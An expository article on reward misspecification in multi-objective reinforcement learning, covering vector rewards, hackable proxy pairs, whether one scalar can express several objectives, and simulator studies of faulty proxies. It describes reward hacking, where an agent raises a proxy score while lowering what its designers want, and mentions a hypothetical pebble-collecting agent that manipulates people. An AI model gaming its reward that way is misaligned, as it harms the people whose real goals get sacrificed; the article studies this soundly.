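# Reward misspecification in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and how far it can be verified

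## Rewards with several objectives, and what it means to specify or verify one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. The designers choose the reward, which defines what counts as doing well. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, they have several objectives, for example that a machine works quickly and that it hurts nobody, and each objective has its own reward signal. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward used in training and what the designers want that is large enough to change which behaviour is best. Better training does not fix this, because it only brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour.

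### A delivery robot with three objectives

An imaginary robot delivers parcels inside an office building, and its owners want it to be fast, safe and quiet. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment: where it is, what it is carrying, how much charge it has left and who is nearby. In each state it takes an action, such as turning, braking or speeding up. The action leads to a new state, which also depends partly on chance, because people step out of offices and lifts arrive late. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state.

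Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the probabilities of the starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each step. The return of one run is the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is its average return. Values put all policies on one scale, and training searches for a policy with a high value.

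With several objectives the single scale disappears. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, get from the ordinary process to the multi-objective one by a single change: the reward at each step becomes a list of numbers, one for each objective. This is the vector reward. If the robot hands over a parcel and in the same second squeezes past a visitor, without making any noise, the vector reward for that step might be (1, −1, 0). Added up over a working day, with no discounting, four policies might compare like this:

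| Policy | Parcels delivered | Close passes | Loud minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 30 | −7 | −8 |
| Steady | 24 | −2 | −4 |
| Creep | 12 | 0 | −1 |
| Clumsy | 20 | −3 | −5 |

Steady beats Clumsy in every column, so an owner who cares about these three objectives has no reason to pick Clumsy. The remaining three policies form the Pareto front, meaning that no other policy does better than any of them on one objective without doing worse on another. Sprint delivers the most, Creep is the safest and quietest, and Steady lies between them. Choosing among the three requires more information than the table gives.

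Someone has to supply a combination rule, a function that turns the list into one number or an ordering (Hayes and colleagues call it a utility function). The most common is the weighted sum. With weights of 0.2 for parcels, 0.6 for close passes and 0.2 for loud minutes, Steady scores 0.2 × 24 − 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.8, ahead of Creep at 2.2 and Sprint at 0.2. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, Sprint wins with 15 against 13.2 for Steady. Some policies on a Pareto front can lose under every choice of weights, so a weighted sum is not always enough.

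A constraint turns one objective into a limit. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write the constrained problem as

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k \ \text{for every } k,$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the total reward, $C^k(\pi)$ the accumulated cost of kind $k$ and $V_k$ its ceiling. If the owners allow three close passes a day and otherwise want parcels, Steady wins. If they allow one, Creep does. A robot gains nothing here by staying further below the ceiling than it must, which may or may not be what the owners had in mind.

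A lexicographic order ranks the objectives, and a lower one counts only among policies that tie on all the higher ones. If safety comes first, parcels second and quiet third, the order selects Creep, even though Steady delivers twelve more parcels a day. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a definition that allows some tolerance. The definition keeps every policy within a margin $\epsilon_1$ of the best on the top objective, then, among those, every policy within $\epsilon_2$ of the best on the next, and so on. With a safety margin of two close passes, Steady is kept and then chosen because it delivers more parcels.

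Designers also have to decide whether the rule applies to average outcomes or to the outcomes of each run. Suppose a fifth policy makes no close passes on half of its days and six on the other half. Its average is three, so it respects a ceiling of three on average but exceeds it on half of the days. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between averaging the outcomes before combining them and combining the outcomes of each run before averaging. A weighted sum gives the same result both ways, but most other rules do not. Their example is medical treatment, where a patient lives with one outcome and not with the mean over many patients. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that designers have to apply a non-linear rule to the accumulated return, because applying it to the reward of each time step gives a different problem.

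### True reward, proxy reward and hackable pairs

The owners could probably say which of two days of the robot's work they preferred. The true reward is one that ranks all behaviours exactly as they would, but almost nobody has written one down. Training uses a proxy reward instead. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, AI-generated labels and programmatic checks as the usual sources of proxy rewards. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

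Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when this can happen. Two reward functions form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. A tie under one reward does not count as a reversal. If the owners' true reward is the weighted sum with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and an engineer trains on the sum with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the two rewards rank Sprint and Steady in opposite order, so the pair is hackable.

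The paper's example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen produces no reversal. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would value those twice as much. Rounding can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen. Whether an incomplete reward is safe therefore depends on how much the neglected part weighs against the distinctions the proxy does make.

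Hackability is a strict test, and a hackable proxy can still lead to the policy the owners want. Suppose the engineer trains the delivery robot with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Sprint now scores 3.9 and Creep 3.4, the reverse of the owners' order, so the pair is hackable. But Steady still comes first, with 5.4, so a training run that finds the best policy delivers what the owners wanted. Skalse and colleagues chose the strict version because training often stops short of the best policy and nobody can predict its path well. They say that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. They also prove that, over all randomised policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards order the policies identically or one reward gives every policy the same value.

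*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which a proxy must correlate with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. A reversal between two mediocre policies no longer makes a proxy hackable, but whether a proxy is hackable now depends on the choice of base policy.

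### Three places where the reward can be wrong

Knox, Allievi and colleagues write in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that to build a reward for a self-driving car, designers must identify all the attributes that matter, quantify them, and combine them into one number. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

A reward can omit an objective. If the delivery robot's reward has no term for noise, the robot will learn to take the fastest safe route, however noisy it is. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that includes progress but omits the passenger's experience. The car may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers dislike, because their discomfort doesn't affect the reward.

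An objective can be included in the reward but measured badly. For example, the owners care whether parcels arrive, but the engineer rewards average speed because wheel speed is easier to log. A robot that laps an empty corridor all day then earns a high reward. Or the reward counts loud minutes only on the ground floor, where the microphone is, and the robot makes its noise upstairs instead.

The combination rule can also be wrong, even when every part is present and well measured. The weights may be wrong, or the engineer may have used a weighted sum where the owners meant a limit. Another error is double counting. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that penalizes the same damage twice, with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs.

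*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies misspecification differently. Its "misweighting" is an error in the combination rule. Its "ontological" errors use a different quantity for the same concept, and its "scope" errors measure the right quantity over only part of the domain, so both mostly concern measurement. But the paper also classifies a proxy that omits political cost altogether as ontological, and that is more plainly a missing objective. Missing objectives are worth keeping separate because an engineer can correct a bad weight by changing it, but no setting of the existing weights will reliably make up for a missing term.

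Designers mostly find these errors by watching what the agent does. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had chosen the rewards in eight driving studies. In all eight, the researchers had defined a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the attributes until the learned policy looked satisfactory. Hayes and colleagues call this workflow "semi-blind" because the designer sees only the few combinations that happened to come up. Doubling the weight on an objective also may not double the result. Hayes and colleagues further object that the method leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as the government accountable for flooding and irrigation from a reservoir.

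### How language models learn from several signals

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt together with the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model usually receives one reward, for the finished reply. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes two sources of this reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge replies, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. Its output is then used as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes instead from a deterministic checker, such as a unit test for a piece of code, a comparison with a known answer, or a theorem prover. A checker applies an exact rule, but usually to something much narrower than the broad quality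 a reward model fallibly estimates.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of this narrowness. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, purely on rule-based rewards, which had no term for the objective of readable prose. The model had poor language skills and mixed languages within its replies. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added later training stages with written examples and preference judgements.

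Current systems combine these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that uses a written rubric to reason about a reply before scoring it. The model being trained also acts as this judge, and DeepSeek trains both abilities together, so the proxy changes during training. DeepSeek also adds length penalties, which differ for each level of reasoning effort. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) makes the same division between checkable and uncheckable tasks, but builds the length penalty into the judging model. The number of objectives can be much higher. Vamplew and colleagues cite a project that trades off 19, including honesty, verbosity and safety.

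Many of these projects turn scores into learning by group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work. A reward model or checker scores them all, and the algorithm converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

the distance from the group's average measured in standard deviations. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. It is grading on a curve. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a separate network to estimate what score to expect, and GRPO saves the memory which that network would take. If all the answers in a group score the same, the rewards give no direction in which to move.

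The usual way to handle several rewards is to add them and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then interferes with how the rewards are combined. For example, with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one answer fails both and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the better answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Meeting the extra objective makes no difference to the training signal for that question, so even if the designer chose a sensible sum, the model may be trained on something else.

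### What "verifying the reward" can mean

The phrase covers at least three questions, and an answer to one of them does not answer the others.

Checking whether a reward matches what people want means comparing the proxy with the true reward. Because the true reward exists only in people's judgements, the evidence has to come from particular cases. Knox and colleagues calculated what published driving rewards would give two imagined drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate scored the crash higher than staying parked. This check requires no training run, but passing it would prove little. They also found no research on how to measure the degree to which a reward conforms to the interests of the people it affects.

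One can also ask whether the trained policy scores well on the reward, taking the reward as given. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each component of the reward separately, along with a count of violations for each constraint, because a single total can hide a bad trade-off between components. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the reward matches what people want. For example, Sprint is the best policy in the table under weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the owners will still be unhappy with its seven close passes a day.

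The remaining question is whether the policy satisfies some stated property in a model of the world, such as that the robot never exceeds one metre per second within two metres of a person. The property need not mention the reward. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) names three components that such a guarantee requires: a world model, a safety specification (a precise statement of what the system must do) and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model. If the model of the building omits its glass doors, the proof can be valid and the robot can still drive into one. The specification can also be incomplete, because people write it. The speed rule above doesn't cover noise, for example, and a specification can omit an objective as easily as a reward can. The risk of misspecification therefore remains, but it lies in the specification, which may be shorter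 and easier to inspect than the reward.

The evidence for any of these answers varies in strength. Testing chosen cases can reveal a fault, but success covers only those cases. A statistical bound uses a sample to cover untried cases too. If the robot completes 300 independent trips without a collision, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its collision rate is below about 1 per cent, because a robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record. Lowering the bound to one in ten thousand takes roughly 30,000 collision-free trips. The bound holds only for trips like those in the sample, so a new building or a retrained policy requires a new sample. Logs from an older controller can replace some of the trips, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that such estimates become harder as the new policy departs from the old one, and that safety violations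 are likely to be very rare in the logs.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification. It covers every run the model permits, including those no tester would think of. The conclusion may still be a probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, includes both systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. A proved collision rate of one in ten thousand is a different kind of result from a bound of the same size based on 30,000 trips without a collision. The proved rate holds for the model and depends on the transition probabilities someone entered into it, while the sampled bound applies to the actual building, with its glass doors, on the days when the robot made the trips.

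## Whether one number can stand for several objectives

A weighted sum turns the vector reward into a single number, or scalar, before training begins, and the agent receives only that number. Some researchers hold that a scalar can express any goal worth giving to an agent, while others hold that the agent needs the whole vector if people are to trust it with important decisions.

### The case for a single number

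In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They define a reward as a scalar and write that it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They also mention the reward hypothesis of their co-author Richard Sutton, a separate conjecture that all goals can be expressed as a reward. This hypothesis matters more to a designer with several objectives than the claim about intelligence does. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that after their 2015 talk on multi-objective learning, Sutton stated that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

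A robot with three objectives still has to do one thing at a time, and if its owners can rank the options consistently, numbers can record the ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made this precise in 1944 with a theorem about lotteries, which attach a probability to each of several outcomes. The theorem assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries and never prefers in a circle. It also assumes that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity), and that mixing a third lottery into two others in the same proportion doesn't change which the person prefers (independence). Under these assumptions, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average.

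The theorem holds however many things the person cares about. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it carries over to reinforcement learning if an outcome is a complete run. An owner who cares about speed, safety and quiet, and whose preferences satisfy the axioms, can therefore score each possible day of the robot's work with a single number. Training usually needs a number for each step. Several later papers add axioms under which the day's number can be split into rewards for each step, although the discount factor may then have to vary from one transition to another.

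### The case for keeping the list

Peter Vamplew and several co-authors argued in 2018 that aligning AI with human values is inherently a multi-objective problem. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues used this argument to reply directly to Silver and colleagues. Their mathematical objection is that weighted sums miss some good compromises, and that some orderings, such as the lexicographic one, cannot be represented by a scalar. Much of the rest of the paper is about what an agent can do with separate reward signals.

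Suppose engineers train a self-driving car on one reward that blends travel time, comfort, safety and fuel, and the price of fuel then rises sharply. They have to write a new reward and train again, because the car has learned only about the old blend. With four separate signals, the car could have learned policies for different weightings in advance, and the engineers would only need to switch between them. Separate objectives can also help when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, because the system can detect that the trade-off is unfamiliar and hand over to a person or shut down. Separate signals also allow better explanations. An agent could report that going left takes a few seconds longer and halves the risk of hitting somebody. With a single total, it could report only that left scored higher.

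Some of the arguments against scalar rewards have more to do with what a reward omits than with its being a scalar. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, and that learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a corporation in order to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble reward is dangerous because it omits everything except pebbles. A vector reward with pebbles as its only entry would be just as dangerous, and a weighted sum, which is still a scalar, would be less dangerous if it included a term for human safety.

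The evidence from biology is also disputed. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single objective can describe what an animal pursues. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues in reply that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. If the state includes how hungry and thirsty the animal is, one reward function can value food differently in different states.

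Each side also regards the other's problem as a special case of its own. Silver and colleagues describe multi-objective learning as a specialised variant of maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector of length one, and that reducing a longer vector to a scalar loses information. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters depends on what the designer knows. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a vector reward reduces to a scalar if one knows how a particular person or use case combines the objectives. A designer who doesn't yet know how to combine them, or expects the combination to change, still needs the vector.

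### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a ground-floor tenant and a top-floor tenant share the delivery robot, and the landlord counts each tenant's parcels as a separate objective. The robot has three possible policies, and the result of each policy does not vary from day to day.

| Policy | Parcels, ground floor | Parcels, top floor |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 10 | 0 |
| Top | 0 | 10 |
| Shuttle | 4 | 4 |

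Shuttle delivers less in total because the robot spends half the day in the lift. A landlord who wants to be fair might still choose it, and neither of the other policies is better for both tenants.

No weighted sum selects Shuttle. If the ground floor has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the top floor has $1-w$, then Ground scores $10w$, Top scores $10(1-w)$, and Shuttle always scores 4. The scores of Ground and Top add up to 10, so at least one is always 5 or more, which beats Shuttle. As an engineer adjusts the weights, the robot switches from serving only one tenant to serving only the other. A rule that maximizes the worse-off tenant's score selects Shuttle, which gives that tenant 4, while Ground and Top each give 0.

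If the robot tosses a coin each morning and follows Ground on heads and Top on tails, each tenant receives 5 parcels a day on average, which is more than either would receive under Shuttle. But every day, one tenant or the other receives nothing.

Whether the coin beats Shuttle depends on the order that Hayes and colleagues distinguish: averaging before combining, or combining before averaging. Let $X$ be the pair of parcel counts for a day and let $u$ be the smaller of the two. For the coin,

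$$u(\mathbb{E}[X]) = \min(5,5) = 5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(X)] = \tfrac12\min(10,0) + \tfrac12\min(0,10) = 0.$$

The scalarised expected return is the score of the average outcome, which is 5 for the coin and 4 for Shuttle. The expected scalarised return is the average of each day's score, which is 0 for the coin and still 4 for Shuttle, because Shuttle's days are all alike. If the parcels are printer paper, which can wait, the tenants notice the average over the month, and the coin is the better policy. If the top-floor tenant is a pharmacy expecting the day's medicines, Shuttle is better.

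The coin also weakens the example as an objection to weighted sums. If only averages count and the robot may randomise, the coin is better than Shuttle for both tenants, so Shuttle is no longer a good compromise that a weighted sum misses. But no choice of weights makes the coin the single best policy either. It scores 5 under any weights, so it ties with Ground and Top when the weights are equal and scores lower than one of them when they are unequal. Training on the sum therefore never gives the robot a reason to toss the coin instead of serving one floor for ever. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* makes the general point that at least one optimal policy for a scalar reward is always deterministic, while a goal with a constraint may have only randomised optimal policies.

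### What a scalar reward can express

An engineer might hope that a cleverer formula than a weighted sum would do better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that it would not, for rewards that are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the present state and action. They start from $k$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_k$ with values $J_1, \dots, J_k$. An objective, in their sense, is any rule that takes these values and ranks all policies. Suppose some Markovian scalar reward produces the same ranking, in an environment with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factor. Then there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ for which

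$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

produces it too. If no weighted sum gives the right ranking, no other Markovian scalar reward does.

The example of the two tenants shows why. When the landlord scores by the worse-off tenant's average, Ground and Top tie at 0. A scalar reward that reproduces this ranking must give both the same value $v$. The coin follows Ground half the time and Top half the time, so its value is also $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 v = v$. But the coin scores 5 under the landlord's rule, above both Ground and Top, so no scalar reward can reproduce the ranking.

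The general proof represents a policy by a vector $m(\pi)$ with one entry for each state-action pair. The entry is the sum, over all time steps, of the discounted probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action. The value of any Markovian reward is then a dot product, so $J_i(\pi) = R_i \cdot m(\pi)$, and the scalar reward has the value $R \cdot m(\pi)$. Because the ranking depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$, two policies that agree on all of these must also have the same scalar value. If a policy gives every action positive probability, any small enough change to $m(\pi)$ in a direction the environment permits produces the vector of another policy. Every such change that leaves all the $J_i$ the same must therefore leave the scalar value the same. By linear algebra, the scalar value is then a weighted sum of the $J_i$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

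The theorem descends from a result in welfare economics that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a linear combination of the members' utilities. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and allowed every lottery over them. Skalse and Abate had to handle infinitely many possible runs, and only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

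They also show that, except in degenerate cases, a scalar Markovian reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic order, a rule based on the worst objective, a count of how many objectives reach their thresholds, or a constraint. A constraint, for example, reduces to a single reward only if every policy meets it, no policy can do better than just reach the limit, or the two objectives rank all policies identically.

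Whether one reward can express a task depends largely on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate require the right ranking of all policies, including the bad ones. If only the best policy mattered, a reward could express any deterministic policy, for instance by giving 1 for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. A landlord could train the robot to follow Shuttle this way, but only after working out Shuttle in full, which leaves the robot little to learn. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because training often stops short of the best policy, which is also why hackability is a strict test. In the earlier table of four policies, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 put Steady first, and so does a ceiling of three close passes a day. But the ceiling ranks Clumsy above Creep, while the weights reverse that order, so a training run that stops short of Steady could end differently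 under the two rules.

The theorem also assumes a single discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite 2022 work by Silviu Pitis and colleagues on sums of rewards that each have their own discount factor. With such a sum, the best policy may change over time even when the state is the same, which no ordinary Markovian reward can cause. This gives some support to another biological argument from Vamplew and colleagues, that an animal must respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours or days.

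Many people are risk-averse and would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs alike, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. An engineer therefore cannot make an agent risk-averse by finding a Markovian reward whose return is such a concave function of the old return.

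Silver and colleagues had listed risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent. The theorem on risk does not contradict this, because it does not apply to their looser definition of reward. In their definition, the environment emits the reward, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Such a reward can be zero until the evening and then equal any function of the day's total.

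### Rewards that depend on the past

To find out how much such freedom adds, Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment.

When the designer scores each run and then averages the scores, a vector reward has no advantage in principle, because with an arbitrary combination rule it can express the same rankings as a single reward with an arbitrary function applied to its total. The proof chooses the single reward so that no two runs have the same total. The total then identifies the run, and the function can assign that run any score the designer wants. Such a function may give very different scores to runs with almost equal totals, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the practical significance of the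 result.

Averaging scores over runs, however, cannot express some objectives. Suppose a designer wants a certain run to occur with probability at least one half and doesn't care about anything above that. No assignment of numbers to runs expresses this, because if making the run more likely raises the average score below one half, it also raises it above one half. The landlord's coin is a similar case, because its value is the average of the values of Ground and Top, however much of the past a scalar reward takes into account. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes averaging scored outcomes as limited to properties of a distribution that can be written as an expectation.

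To get all the extra power of scoring averages, a designer may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to ten million rewards for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Some lexicographic orders also do not fit any assignment of real numbers to policies, because each level of the top objective would need its own interval to hold the levels of the next, and the number line does not have room for that many separate intervals.

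A defender of scalars can reply that rankings like the landlord's break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and so are unreasonable. Subramani and colleagues raise this possibility without settling it. The earlier ceiling of three close passes a day, applied to averages, breaks the independence axiom. It ranks Creep above Sprint, which makes seven close passes a day. But a robot that follows Sprint on a random three days in seven, and Creep on the rest, averages exactly three close passes and nearly 20 parcels, against Creep's 12. The ceiling therefore ranks this mixture above Creep, which independence forbids. An insurer who pays claims by the year may find nothing wrong with that ranking, though a visitor who meets the robot on a Sprint day probably will.

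For objectives that concern each run, designers can still use a scalar reward if they enlarge the state. For example, the robot's state could include how many parcels each tenant has received today, with a reward of 1 whenever the smaller count rises. Without discounting, Shuttle would then receive 4 a day, while Ground, Top and the coin would receive nothing. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which applies when the states are fixed and policies are ranked by averages. A reward machine achieves the same result more compactly, using a small automaton to track the task's stage and change the reward accordingly.

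Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that with a non-linear rule the agent learns slowly, because it gets no reward until the score can be calculated at the end of the episode. If rewards are not discounted, the designer can avoid this by giving the agent each change in the score as a reward when it happens. Their stronger objection is that if the state has to carry a running total for every objective, the agent already has the vector, and it seems odd to let it learn only from the scalar. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) identifies a further drawback, which also affects agents that learn from vectors. An agent whose decisions depend on running totals needs its reward signals for as long as it operates, so if people counted close passes by hand during training, someone has to keep counting them after deployment.

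### The rule that somebody must choose

If the combination rule is a fixed weighted sum, the vector adds nothing to the choice of policy. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the summed reward. The vector is useful when the rule is non-linear, when it may change, or when the people concerned disagree about it. In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues apply the multi-objective approach to pluralistic alignment, which aims at AI that serves people with different values.

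In each of these cases, somebody still has to supply a rule. Like Hayes and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues do not want to leave that choice to engineers. They would have the agent learn policies for many possible rules, so that people with the authority to choose can compare the results. This takes more computation than training on a single weighted sum, and the amount grows with the number of objectives. They also concede that the practical advantages of this approach do not refute a theoretical hypothesis about reward.

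A vector reward also does not prevent mistakes in the rule that combines the objectives. A landlord who wants both tenants to get parcels every day, but tells the engineer to maximise the worse-off tenant's average, will get the coin-flip policy. Both objectives are present and well measured, and the only misspecification is that the rule averages before taking the minimum instead of after.

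## Missing terms and wrong weights in simulated traffic, epidemics and medicine

A combination rule can weigh only the objectives included in the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps increasing its score on a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level.

### How optimisation drains what the proxy omits

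Their model describes the world by $L$ attributes, each a number measuring something people value. A utility function $U$ serves as the true reward and rises with every attribute. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute because having more of any of them uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. A robot then changes the world gradually, always within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible.

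In any final state the robot reaches, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed budget to increase a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100, so the best state gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly toward those two, utility first climbs to 20 and then declines. If no attribute can fall below zero, the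 system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two. The proxy has risen from 6 to 14.1, while utility has fallen from 18 to 14.1.

That loss is limited. Losses can be unlimited only if an attribute left out of the reward has a low enough minimum value. The proof also requires that, for every utility level, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

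An example with two attributes shows what these conditions do. Let $x$ stand for parcels and $y$ for quiet, measured as departures from today's level, with $x + y \le 0$ and a proxy that counts only $x$. If $U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$, each further gain is worth less than the last and each further loss hurts more. Utility today is −2. At $x = 5$ and $y = -5$ it is about −148, and at $x = 10$ and $y = -10$ it is about −22,000. If something stops $y$ from going below −1, utility never drops below about −3.1. If $U$ is instead $x + y$, the robot can trade quiet for parcels forever without making anyone worse off, because each unit gained makes up for the unit lost. The theorem depends heavily on diminishing returns, which are common enough to make the assumption plausible.

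Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute that the proxy omits at its present level. A rise in a suitably chosen proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid changing a long list of things that nobody has written down. In the second, a person revises the proxy at regular intervals or switches the robot off. If the robot may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, because before the first check it could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one.

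The analysis therefore assumes an efficient robot, one that reduces unnamed attributes only when doing so increases named ones. A person can then name the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of budget, let the robot work for a while, and draw up a new list. Utility improves steadily if the robot changes things slowly relative to how often the person updates the list, though it can stop improving before it reaches the best state. Combining both remedies reaches the best state if, in addition, utility is concave and the budget constraint is convex. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each moment, and much of that knowledge was missing from the proxy.

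The theorem concerns an agent that optimizes to the limit. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) records doubts about how far the theorem applied to real-world settings of the time.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested the effects of misspecified rewards in four simulators. In a simulator, researchers can write down both a true reward and a proxy, train agents on the proxy, and score them on both. The first simulator models cars on a highway. The second models COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas, where the agent sees test results and decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which has five settings. In the third, an agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along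 a river and shoots at enemies.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost weighted too low | No | No |
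| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too low | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

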